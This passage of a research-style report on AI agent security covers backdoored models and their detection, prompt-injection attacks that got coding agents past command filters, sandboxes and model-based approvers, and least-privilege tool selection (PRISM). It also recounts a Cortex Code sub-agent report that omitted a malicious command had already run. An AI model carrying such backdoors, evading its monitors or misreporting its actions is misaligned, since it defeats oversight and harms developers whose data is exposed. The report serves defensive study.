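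Recognizing the call is the difficult part. The researchers searched for a string of text they had planted themselves, which a real defender couldn't do. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead, but haven't tested this on other commands. Since the classifier flags 16 percent of legitimate commands, a signal of 2 to 4 percent could easily go unnoticed among its false alarms.

The weight audit compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was based on. Every fine-tune changes the weights, so the audit also needs a clean model with the same training to show how much change is normal. The researchers measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

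$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the fraction of weights no larger than $x$. A value of 0 means the two sets of weights have the same distribution. The largest value for any part of the network was 0.0067 in the poisoned 4-billion model and 0.0030 in the clean one. For the 8-billion models, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

Part of this gap arose because the poisoned models had twice as much data and so trained for longer. After the same number of training steps, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model's value was only 1.25 times that of the clean one, below the researchers' proposed threshold of 1.3. The researchers also had only one clean model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much clean models differ from one another. And a defender has to train the clean model using the method the publisher describes, but a malicious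 publisher could lie about that method.

On an alignment benchmark for truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6 and the clean one 55.3. The poisoned models did better than the clean ones on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model did worse on one social bias benchmark, by almost 8 points, but the 4-billion-parameter models showed no comparable gap. These benchmarks measure average behavior on ordinary questions, so a backdoor that needs a trigger barely affects the scores.

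### Finding or removing an unknown trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The method ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it, compared with a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An auditor could then try phrases containing that token.

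But Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to evade it. The method then failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method might also have trouble with SilentCall's date, because Khilar expects it to be weakest on triggers made of common tokens. Methods that inspect weights can also do worse on larger models. One that Khilar cites separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that run the model have done better in some tests, and the best one Khilar cites found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives.

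Cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. They don't establish whether an attacker who only fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, as in SilentCall, can hide a backdoor equally well. Khilar's results suggest that backdoors planted by fine-tuning may often leave traces.

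Even a rough idea of the trigger can help an investigator decide where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker. The method found a group of phrases about deployment, though none of them activated the backdoor.

A defender could also try to remove the backdoor without finding it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to do this on agents that call tools. They trained a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into a model that already had one, then trained the second one out, hoping the original would disappear too. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. After they removed the second one, the original worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40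 cases. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't require knowing the original trigger, but a defender who doesn't know that trigger can't confirm that the method worked.

### Why filtering inputs doesn't help

A filter for planted instructions would find none in SilentCall because the conversation contains only an honest request and the correct date. The filter's developers could make it remove the date if they knew the date was the trigger, but otherwise they would have no reason to.

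Removing everything that might be a trigger isn't possible either. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could serve as well as a date, and Back-Reveal's triggers were words that users needed for their questions. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski used the presence of a shell tool as the trigger, so the backdoor stayed inactive when someone tried the model as a plain chatbot. An agent can't do much work without dates, topics or tools. A company could give its agent a false date, but that would disable only backdoors that depend on the date, and it would break any task that needs the real one.

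System messages don't reliably prevent the hidden command either. Haryati and Zychlinski added ones that told their model to skip any startup routines or not to use tools unless the user asked, but it still ran the command in all 20 trials.

### Controls that still work when the model is hostile

Permission checks outside the model still work when the model itself is malicious, and several simpler measures would also have interfered with SilentCall's command.

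The command collected credentials from the environment where the agent's commands ran. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend keeping credentials out of that environment. Other software can fetch short-lived credentials when a task needs them, so a command that copies the whole environment would copy nothing of value. They also recommend applying least privilege to tools by giving an agent only the ones it needs, since an agent without a shell can't run a shell command even if its model has a strong tendency to write one.

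The stolen data also has to leave the machine. Zhang and Pei recommend that companies restrict an agent's tools to approved addresses and check outgoing calls for long encoded strings or data from the user's stored profile. They also recommend separating the tools that read private data from the tools that send data out, so that an agent needs explicit permission to use both in one task. They haven't tested these proposals. An approved list has to cover every route out of the machine, including the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. In the October study, restricting name lookups to an approved list contained the attack. Data can still escape if the list includes a large storage service where the attacker also has an account.

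Companies can also plant fake credentials, often called canaries, that no legitimate program uses. If someone tries to log in with one, the company learns that its agent or something near it has leaked data. A canary doesn't prevent the theft, but unlike most monitors it produces very few false alarms. Logs of the tool calls, rather than the agent's own summaries, would help trace the source of the leak.

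None of these controls would have stopped Hubinger's sleeper agents, which wrote insecure code when users asked for code. Doing that requires no forbidden tool, credentials or outside address. A company that uses a model to write software therefore also has to review and test the code, no matter who published the model.

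## Coding agents that approve their own commands

Coding agents run shell commands to install packages, run tests and search files, usually with all the permissions of the developer who started them. The first coding agents asked the developer to approve each command, but many now leave most approvals to a filter or a second model. If the filter or model wrongly approves a command, that command runs without human review and with access to the developer's files, keys and databases.

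### Why developers stopped approving each command

Frequent approval prompts keep a person at the screen. When Anthropic announced automatic approval for its coding agent in March 2026, it wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with the usual prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

People also stop reading the prompts. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate is partly justified. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of users in its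 internal traffic allowed every command that starts Python, a programming language that can do almost anything a shell can.

Developers have found two ways to replace the person who approves commands. A command filter compares the text of each command with lists of safe or dangerous commands, and the harness runs the safe ones without human approval. A model-based approver checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it, much like the monitor that Armada tested against SilentCall. Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both use such a model.

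Automatic approval saves a lot of waiting. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, which approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25 percent more code changes, though those who chose it may already have been heavier users. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026.

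### Cortex Code and the stored database login

On February 2, 2026, the data company Snowflake released Cortex Code, a coding agent that can also query a customer's Snowflake databases. Three days later, the security company PromptArmor reported a way to make the agent run an attacker's program. Snowflake fixed the flaw on February 28, and the two companies disclosed it on March 16.

PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes a demonstration in which a developer asks the agent for help with an open-source project found online. The agent reads instructions planted in the project's documentation and issues a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. The developer is never asked to approve the command.

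Two protections should have prevented this. Cortex Code had a filter that divided each command into parts and skipped the approval prompt only if every part was on its safe list. The filter didn't check some parts, so it treated a dangerous command as safe. The developer had also turned on a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. The agent could ask to run a command outside the sandbox, since legitimate work sometimes requires it, and a person was supposed to approve each request. But that approval depended on the same filter, so one mistake defeated both protections. According to PromptArmor, users could have changed a setting to prevent any command from running outside the sandbox.

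Once the attacker's program was running, it no longer needed the model. It found the login tokens Cortex Code had stored and used them to copy and then delete every table in a test database. If the victim had had more privileges, the program could also have created new accounts or locked out the legitimate users. Customers could limit the role the agent used for its queries, but this didn't help, because the program used the stored tokens directly and they kept the user's full access.

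PromptArmor estimated that the attack worked about half the time, but didn't say how many attempts it made. Snowflake also describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and model-dependent" in its security bulletin, *CVE-2026-6442*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-6442* gives the flaw a severity of 8.3 out of 10. A flaw that works only half the time is easier to miss in testing but not much less useful to an attacker. If attempts are independent, a security team that tries the attack three times has a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who plants instructions in a popular project gets a new attempt with every developer who opens it.

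### A warning about a command that had already run

Cortex Code can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own conversation. In one of PromptArmor's runs, the main agent started a sub-agent to explore the project, and that sub-agent started another, which ran the malicious command. The results reached the main agent through two reports. The main agent told the user that it had found a malicious command in the project and advised against running it, but didn't mention that the command had already run.

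Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A sub-agent normally returns a short account of its work, and each new account can leave something out. Here the final account mentioned that the command had been found but omitted that it had been run. The user would have reason to feel protected and be less likely to cancel the stolen login or check the database. The command log recorded the execution, so an interface that displayed executed commands directly from the log would have avoided the error.

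The user's request can also get lost when the main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so to an approver that looks only there, the user seems to have authorized everything. Anthropic therefore has its approving model check a task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. The model checks again when the sub-agent finishes, using the full history of the sub-agent's actions. If this second check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but can't undo anything. In the Cortex case, such a check could have corrected the report but could not have restored the tables.

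### Three findings from the summer of 2026

The Cortex Code flaw was a faulty filter in one product, but three sets of findings published between June 30 and early August 2026 covered many more agents. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* surveyed open-source agents. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, tested the models that approve commands in Claude Code and Codex. Elad Meged of Novee Security examined how three companies' agents behave in automated workflows. The table includes only Meged's finding on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent.

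| Finding | Agents | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI | 11 open-source agents | 10 could run harmful commands without approval | Weak filters, no filter, or a container that users can turn off |
| AI Now Institute | Claude Code and Codex | Both ran an attacker's program | The approver judged a harmful action to be safe |
| Novee | Gemini CLI | Commands outside the operator's list could run | The software didn't apply the list |

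Five of the ten agents in Adversa's survey had filters that failed, though news of the survey can leave the impression that all ten did. Three others had no filter and relied on a person to approve commands, a step users can turn off in the settings. The remaining two ran commands in a disposable container, which users can also turn off. The weakest filter missed all 16 of Adversa's test commands, while one of the better ones missed 2 of 13.

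Adversa AI acknowledges that the attack also works only if the model issues the harmful command and no person or container blocks it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in all the live tests, reliably refused a blunt request for a destructive command but often issued the same command when it appeared to be part of a project's routine work.

The eleventh agent, Continue, did much better. Its filter first determines how the shell will interpret a command, and prompts the user when the interpretation is uncertain. In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands in the live test. In automatic mode, with nobody there to answer the prompts, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. Developers using the default mode also have to confirm several harmless commands in an ordinary session, and interruptions like these lead them to turn on automatic mode.

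Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute tested coding agents that use a model to approve commands. They added a malicious program and misleading documentation to an open-source library, then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the program without requesting approval. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the two newer Claude models detected that the added files didn't fit with the rest but still ran the program. The researchers say they repeated the attack many times but give no success rate, so the test shows that these approvers can fail but not how often.

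Google had recommended a strict list of permitted commands for Gemini CLI workflows that process text from strangers. But according to Google's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list in its automatic mode, so an operator who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted all of them. Operators could not tell this from their settings. The advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and credits both Novee and Pillar Security. Google published it with a fix in April, about three months before Novee's wider findings.

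Those wider findings concern what happens after an approval. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged describes software that approves a command because it only reads data, after which another part of the workflow publishes the output. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they disclose a secret. He recommends checking again at the point of use. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 distrust of remembered permission checks applies here almost unchanged.

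### Why approving a command differs from approving its effect

The findings support a more general argument against treating automatic approval as a security boundary:

1. The approver decides by examining the text of a command.
2. The computer carries out the command's effect, which also depends on the files and settings already on the machine.
3. The same text can therefore have a safe effect on one machine and a harmful one on another.
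4. An attacker who influences what the agent reads may influence both the command and the files it uses.
5. A model that examines those files to predict the effect is reading the attacker's material, and may come to the same wrong conclusion as the agent.

The first four premises apply to any approver, including a person. The approver decides from the command's text, but the developer needs the command's effect to be safe, and that effect also depends on the state of the machine. For example, a command that runs a project's tests has the same text whatever the tests do, and if a stranger wrote the tests, the stranger has chosen a large part of that state. Continue's filter reduces the difference between the text and the shell's interpretation of it, but text and effect can also differ in other ways.

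The fifth premise is more open to dispute. Anthropic designed its approver to avoid the problem by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The approver doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions planted in them can't reach it directly. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, because reasoning that led the agent to a bad action might also persuade the approver. When Anthropic included this material, the approver did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

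But an approver that can't read a file also can't tell what the file will do. Anthropic instructs its approver to judge an action's real effect. The approver can see a script the agent has just written, because it appears in the agent's tool calls, but it can't see inside a program that came with a downloaded project. This may be how AI Now's attack got past auto mode, since the user had asked for security testing and the command looked like a security test. The approver let the program run even though Anthropic's default rules list running code from outside repositories among the things to block. Showing the approver more would help it judge effects but would also make it easier to mislead. Better training may improve its judgment either way, but the developer still can't verify an action's effect from the approval alone.

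### What people and automatic approvers catch

The main evidence for automatic approval is a comparison with human reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

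Anthropic reports that the testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. A person and auto mode together would therefore have caught

$$937 + 6 = 943$$

of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. For people working like these testers, adding human approval to the automatic kind achieves almost nothing. But the testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and might have read more carefully if they had. The study measures habitual approval, which is what most developers seem to give, and it doesn't show how well an attentive expert would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Google's confirmations in Gemini face the same difficulty, because they protect only users who read them.

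In Anthropic's March evaluation, the automatic approver wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is about nine misses, too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but then misread something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Later work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reduced the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

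Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex with Auto-review, succeeded in 5.83 percent of attempts. But even without any approver, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the models' own resistance explains most of Claude's result. The test is also limited because its scenarios used browser tools and attacks optimized against an older Claude model. Earlier the same month, AI Now had made Sonnet 5, one of the three Claude models tested, run a malicious program.

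Khlaaf and Milanov agree with Anthropic that people approve requests without reading them, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They advise organizations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data, and they don't consider human approval a remedy. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disputes the broader claim that their result undermines AI's use in defensive security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he attributes the problem to a common setup that puts untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process with only a classifier as protection. His position seems more useful for most companies, because the experiment tested that combination and a company can separate its parts without giving up automated security review.

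The vendors' fixes have also helped. Snowflake's reached customers automatically when they next started the program. Google now applies the permitted list in automatic mode. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws Meged found, and that OpenAI split the affected Codex workflow into isolated jobs. Splitting the workflow removes a path between stages, so it should also help against undiscovered attacks. Anthropic's early patches were narrower. Meged stressed that they weren't lazy, but he found a way around each one, and each new attack was harder to detect.

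### What a sandbox and short-lived credentials would still limit

Willison (2026) writes in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a blog post on PromptArmor's report, that lists of permitted commands "feel inherently unreliable to me". In a sandbox, the operating system refuses access when a program tries to use a forbidden file or network address, so the control doesn't depend on predicting a command's effect from how it looks.

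Codex combines the two approaches. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs by default with no network access and typically can't touch anything outside the current project. *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model replaces the person only when the agent asks to cross that boundary. A mistake inside the sandbox can damage the project but can't send its contents elsewhere. The remaining risk lies in requests to leave the sandbox, which the model approves 99 percent of the time. OpenAI also limits which outside addresses Codex may contact when its own staff use it, according to *Running Codex safely*.

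If the malicious commands had stayed inside Cortex Code's sandbox, its network limits might have blocked the download of the attacker's program, and its file limits could have protected the stored login. But an agent that queries a database needs access to it, so planted instructions could still lead the agent to run a harmful query with its ordinary tool inside the sandbox. The AI Now Institute adds that sandboxes have flaws, and cites two published ones in Claude Code's, though it didn't test an escape itself. Anthropic says sandboxes also take work to maintain because each new capability must be configured, which is one reason developers turn them off.

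Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login remains useful, but even a 15-minute expiry would not have stopped the program in PromptArmor's demonstration, which could use the login as soon as it found it. Restricting what the login permits would have limited the damage. With read-only access, the program could have copied the tables but not deleted them, and with access to one project's tables, it could have copied only those. These restrictions must apply to the credential itself, because Cortex Code's separate limit on the agent's role had no effect once another program had the login.

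According to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, Pillar Security started with one exposed credential and used stolen data to trigger other automated tasks until it had permission to change Gemini CLI's source code. An attacker could have used that permission to reach the people who install Gemini CLI. Pillar advises developers to treat an agent as privileged code execution and not to leave the workflow's credentials stored on the machine where it runs.

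Snowflake (2026) announced in September that PromptArmor would test some Snowflake products before release. The first is a new sandbox for Cortex Code that uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Commands inside the virtual machine can't read the developer's files unless someone shares them. The agent needs a database login to run queries, so that login will still need its own limits.

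## PRISM: cutting an agent's tools down to what its task needs

Most agents have access to far more tools than any one task requires. When an agent connects to tools through MCP, the harness usually lists every tool from every connected server at the start of a session, and the agent may call any of them until the session ends. An assistant asked to look up a failed software release can therefore also delete files and send email. Listing every tool spares developers from working out what each task needs, but it violates the 1975 principle of least privilege.

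Products often ask for more access than their features use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that did this. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading email, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting it. The permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

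*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to choose an agent's tools automatically before it starts work. Luo and colleagues assume that planted instructions will sometimes succeed. PRISM limits which tools a model can use when it follows such an instruction, but doesn't stop it from following one. It relies on the harness to refuse every call to a tool outside the chosen set. Luo and colleagues don't consider backdoored models, but the harness would refuse such calls from them too.

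### Removing a tool to see whether the task still works

An agent's frequent use of a tool doesn't always mean that its task needs the tool. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an operations assistant has to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. It has 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, meaning that they can do something irreversible or send data out. The assistant searches the logs with a shell in 31 percent of runs, so someone choosing tools by past use would keep the shell. But when PRISM takes the shell away and runs the task again, the assistant reads copies of the logs in cloud storage and still finishes. Without the tool that reads cloud files, its success rate falls from 93 to 5 percent.

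PRISM defines how necessary a tool is as the difference between these two success rates. For a tool $t$, a task $\tau$ and a set $S$ of other available tools,

$$\mathcal{N}(t \mid \tau, S) = \Pr[Y{=}1 \mid do(m_S{=}1, m_t{=}1), \tau] - \Pr[Y{=}1 \mid do(m_S{=}1, m_t{=}0), \tau],$$

where $Y=1$ means that the task succeeds, and $m$ is a list with a 1 for each available tool and a 0 for each missing one. The $do$ means that the experimenters set the list themselves instead of observing which tools the agent happens to use. The cloud file reader scores $0.93 - 0.05 = 0.88$, and the shell scores about zero.

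These experiments are possible because the agent works in a sandbox that the researchers can reset before every run. However, 47 tools have about 140 trillion possible combinations, so they can't test them all. PRISM tries 512 combinations of task and tools for each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. PRISM concentrates on combinations where the prediction is uncertain and the agent keeps only a few tools, many of them high-risk.

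### Grouping tasks into roles

A separate tool list for every task would be hard for an administrator to review, so PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role one list. It does this with an information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen outcome. Here the data $X$ are records of the agent's runs, the compressed version $Z$ is the role, and the outcome $Y$ is whether the task succeeds. PRISM looks for the roles that minimize

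$$\mathcal{L}_{IB} = I(Z;X) - \beta I(Z;Y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m^{(Z)}\rVert_1 + \rho \lVert m^{(Z)} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert_1\right].$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Keeping $I(Z;X)$ small makes the roles general, because each role retains little detail about any particular run. The term with $\beta$ favors roles whose tools are enough to complete the task. The last term penalizes permissions by adding the number of tools in the role to $\rho$ times the number of high-risk tools. If $\rho$ is 2, for example, a role with ten tools, three of them high-risk, has a penalty of $10 + 2 \times 3 = 16$. Replacing one of the three with a harmless tool lowers the penalty to 14.

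PRISM chooses the number of roles from the data. With too few roles, unlike tasks share one, and either some of them fail or the role includes tools that most of its tasks don't need. Adding roles helps a lot at first and then very little, so PRISM stops near the point where the benefit levels off. It produced 6.7 roles on average.

Before the agent starts a new task, a separate model, the router, picks a role for it from the task description alone. This protects the choice from text planted in emails or web pages, since the agent hasn't opened any yet. When the router is unsure, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8 percent of sessions.

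### How PRISM measures the blast radius

Two roles with equally many tools can differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them. PRISM draws a map of the tools with an arrow from one to another if the output of the first can serve as input to the second. A tool that lists files returns paths, for instance, and a tool that deletes files takes a path. It also adds arrows where values such as credentials passed from one tool to another in test runs. The blast radius for a tool list $m$ and an entry point $e$, the tool through which the attacker gets in, is

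$$BR(m,e) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(e,m) \cap \mathcal{H}|}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

the share of all high-risk tools $\mathcal{H}$ that the attacker can reach from $e$ using only tools on the list. PRISM assumes that the attacker picks the best entry point and searches for the list that does least badly in that case. In the operations example, an attacker who plants text in the logs can reach only one high-risk tool, the one that files reports. Measured against that assistant's 21 high-risk tools, the blast radius is $1/21$, or about 5 percent.

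When Luo and colleagues left out the search for the attacker's best entry point, the average blast radius rose from 15.9 to 27.3 percent, while the agents completed almost as many tasks.

The map included 93.8 percent of the tools an attacker actually reached in 200 trials, but it missed some cases where the model passed on a credential in ordinary prose. David C's stricter standard assumes that injected text might use any tool the agent has, so the blast radius is the share of high-risk tools on the list, whether or not any arrows connect them. The measure also gives every high-risk tool equal weight, so filing a bug report counts as much as transferring money.

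### Results on three benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks (AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu). They repeated each experiment five times with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares PRISM with full access and with Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments. The last column comes from 486 planted-instruction cases in AgentDojo.

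| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius | Attacks that led to a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% | 58.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% | 6.1% |

PRISM removed 78.3 percent of the tools per role, and task success fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. A traditional method that builds roles from records of past use did much worse, completing 64.2 percent of tasks with a blast radius of 58.6 percent. The traditional method dropped tools that tasks rarely needed and kept dangerous ones that agents used often.

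PRISM correctly judged whether a task would still succeed in 88.7 percent of tests that removed one or two tools. This figure somewhat overstates its accuracy in practice, because PRISM's final lists keep only about a fifth of the tools. In tests that kept 20 to 40 percent of the tools, accuracy was 81.4 percent.

The comparison with other defenses depends heavily on the benchmark. CaMeL completed 77.1 percent of the tasks here, but far fewer in the tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues. PRISM could also do worse outside its benchmarks. Its sandboxes return a narrower range of results than real services do, so a tool that seems unnecessary in a sandbox may be needed in real use. And if a company's tasks change, the roles will fit them less well until someone reruns the experiments.

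### Five levels of access, with one invoice

PRISM narrows only the list of tools. Surapani and colleagues call this the inventory level and distinguish it from four others. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for the amount and due date of invoice 1047 from a supplier. The assistant is connected to company files, email and the payment system.

| Level | What the assistant gets | What this prevents |
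|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A tool for reading files, but none for email or payments | A payment that text in the invoice asks for |
| Invocation | Use of that tool only until it has read the invoice | Further reading after the task needs none |
| Argument | Invoice 1047 only | Opening the salary folder |
| Data | The amount and due date, not the whole document | Disclosure of the supplier's bank details |
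| Delegation | For a sub-agent that converts the currency, the amount and no file access | A second agent with the first one's permissions |

The data level can also keep an instruction hidden in the invoice from reaching the model, if ordinary software extracts the two values and accepts only a number and a date.

Removing a tool helps only if no remaining tool can do the same thing. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared operating modes of three coding agents on 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it a shell, which can also edit files. Plan mode could therefore produce the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell and could produce only 76 outcomes.

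Limits on a tool's arguments matter when the task and the attacker need the same tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, but the notice contains a planted instruction to redirect another of the user's regular payments to the attacker. Both changes use the tool for updating scheduled payments, so a list of allowed tool names must permit both or neither. ServiceNow's sample agent had a similar problem because one of its tools could create records in any table.

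Sharma and colleagues estimated how much this matters across the whole benchmark. Lists of exactly the tools each task needed, with no limit on arguments, would still have allowed 99 of 609 attacks. Lists that also fixed the arguments would have allowed one. But they built both kinds of list from the benchmark's answers, and a real system has to work out the right arguments during the task.

Developers often neglect the delegation level. In every Codex mode that Chen and colleagues examined, a sub-agent had the same authority as the agent that started it. In Gemini CLI's default mode, an investigator sub-agent had only about a fifth of its parent's authority on their scale.

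### What narrowing access costs

Access that is too narrow stops legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses for this on thousands of possible tool calls. Some were calls that the task needed or could reasonably include, and the others were unnecessary. They measured the excess access each defense left open by weighting each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table gives their results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions.

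| Defense | Excess access left open | Tasks completed without and with the defense | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% | 8.8% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% | 41.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6%, 87.6% | 22.7% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6%, 50.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4%, 89.0% | 1.3–2.5%, on a smaller set |

Progent and AC4A left about the same amount of access open, but AC4A lowered task completion by 35 points and Progent didn't lower it at all. AC4A writes its rules once, from the user's request, whereas Progent revises them as results arrive. Progent still refused more than a fifth of the legitimate calls. An agent can often work around a refusal because many tasks can be done in more than one order, but refusing even one call that a task requires makes the task fail. The number of refusals is therefore a poor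 predictor of how much a defense will disrupt an agent's work.

Asking the user avoids some wrong refusals but takes the user's time. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions an agent's plan needs and asks the user to grant any that are missing. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Grouping similar operations reduced the number of questions, but a grant then covers the whole group.

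A user who chooses "always allow" to avoid such questions can undo the narrowing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search one project folder without asking again. The permission applies to the search tool itself, so the agent can later search the user's other folders. Similarly, always allowing a tool that both lists and deletes files also allows it to delete them.

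Choosing permissions can add little delay if ordinary software does it. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took. For tasks involving several applications, the average rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds, and its choices were often too broad.

An alternative to removing tools is to label each one with how powerful it is and let the model choose the weakest one that works. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that these labels often only delay the use of a more powerful tool, especially after a weaker one has failed. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but the paper treats both as additions to outside enforcement.

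Sometimes there is also no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets may allow different operations even though each is enough for the task and neither has a permission that could be removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports this for about 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2 percent of tasks on Google's. Someone then has to decide which extra power is less dangerous, and PRISM leaves this choice to people by offering several lists for each role. In the operations example, one alternative let the assistant comment on existing bug reports instead of creating new ones, and the administrator chose the version that suited the team.

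### Modest permissions that add up

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository may look low-risk in each system, while the combination lets it do things that nobody approved as a whole. Access also tends to grow. For example, a team gives an agent read permission, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds broad write permission without reconsidering the agent's role.

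The same thing can happen across several agents, a case PRISM doesn't address. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes judging each agent by what it can do itself plus what it could get other agents to do. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly.

In Parisel's invented company, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue and can read a financial release once it has approval. A deciding agent reads the queue and grants approvals but can't open the release. The requesting agent can't approve anything, but it supplies the evidence for the decision, so an attacker who controls it may be able to obtain approval as well.

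Parisel also uses the term "blast radius", but for the distance between two actions in the company's structure:

$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}.$$

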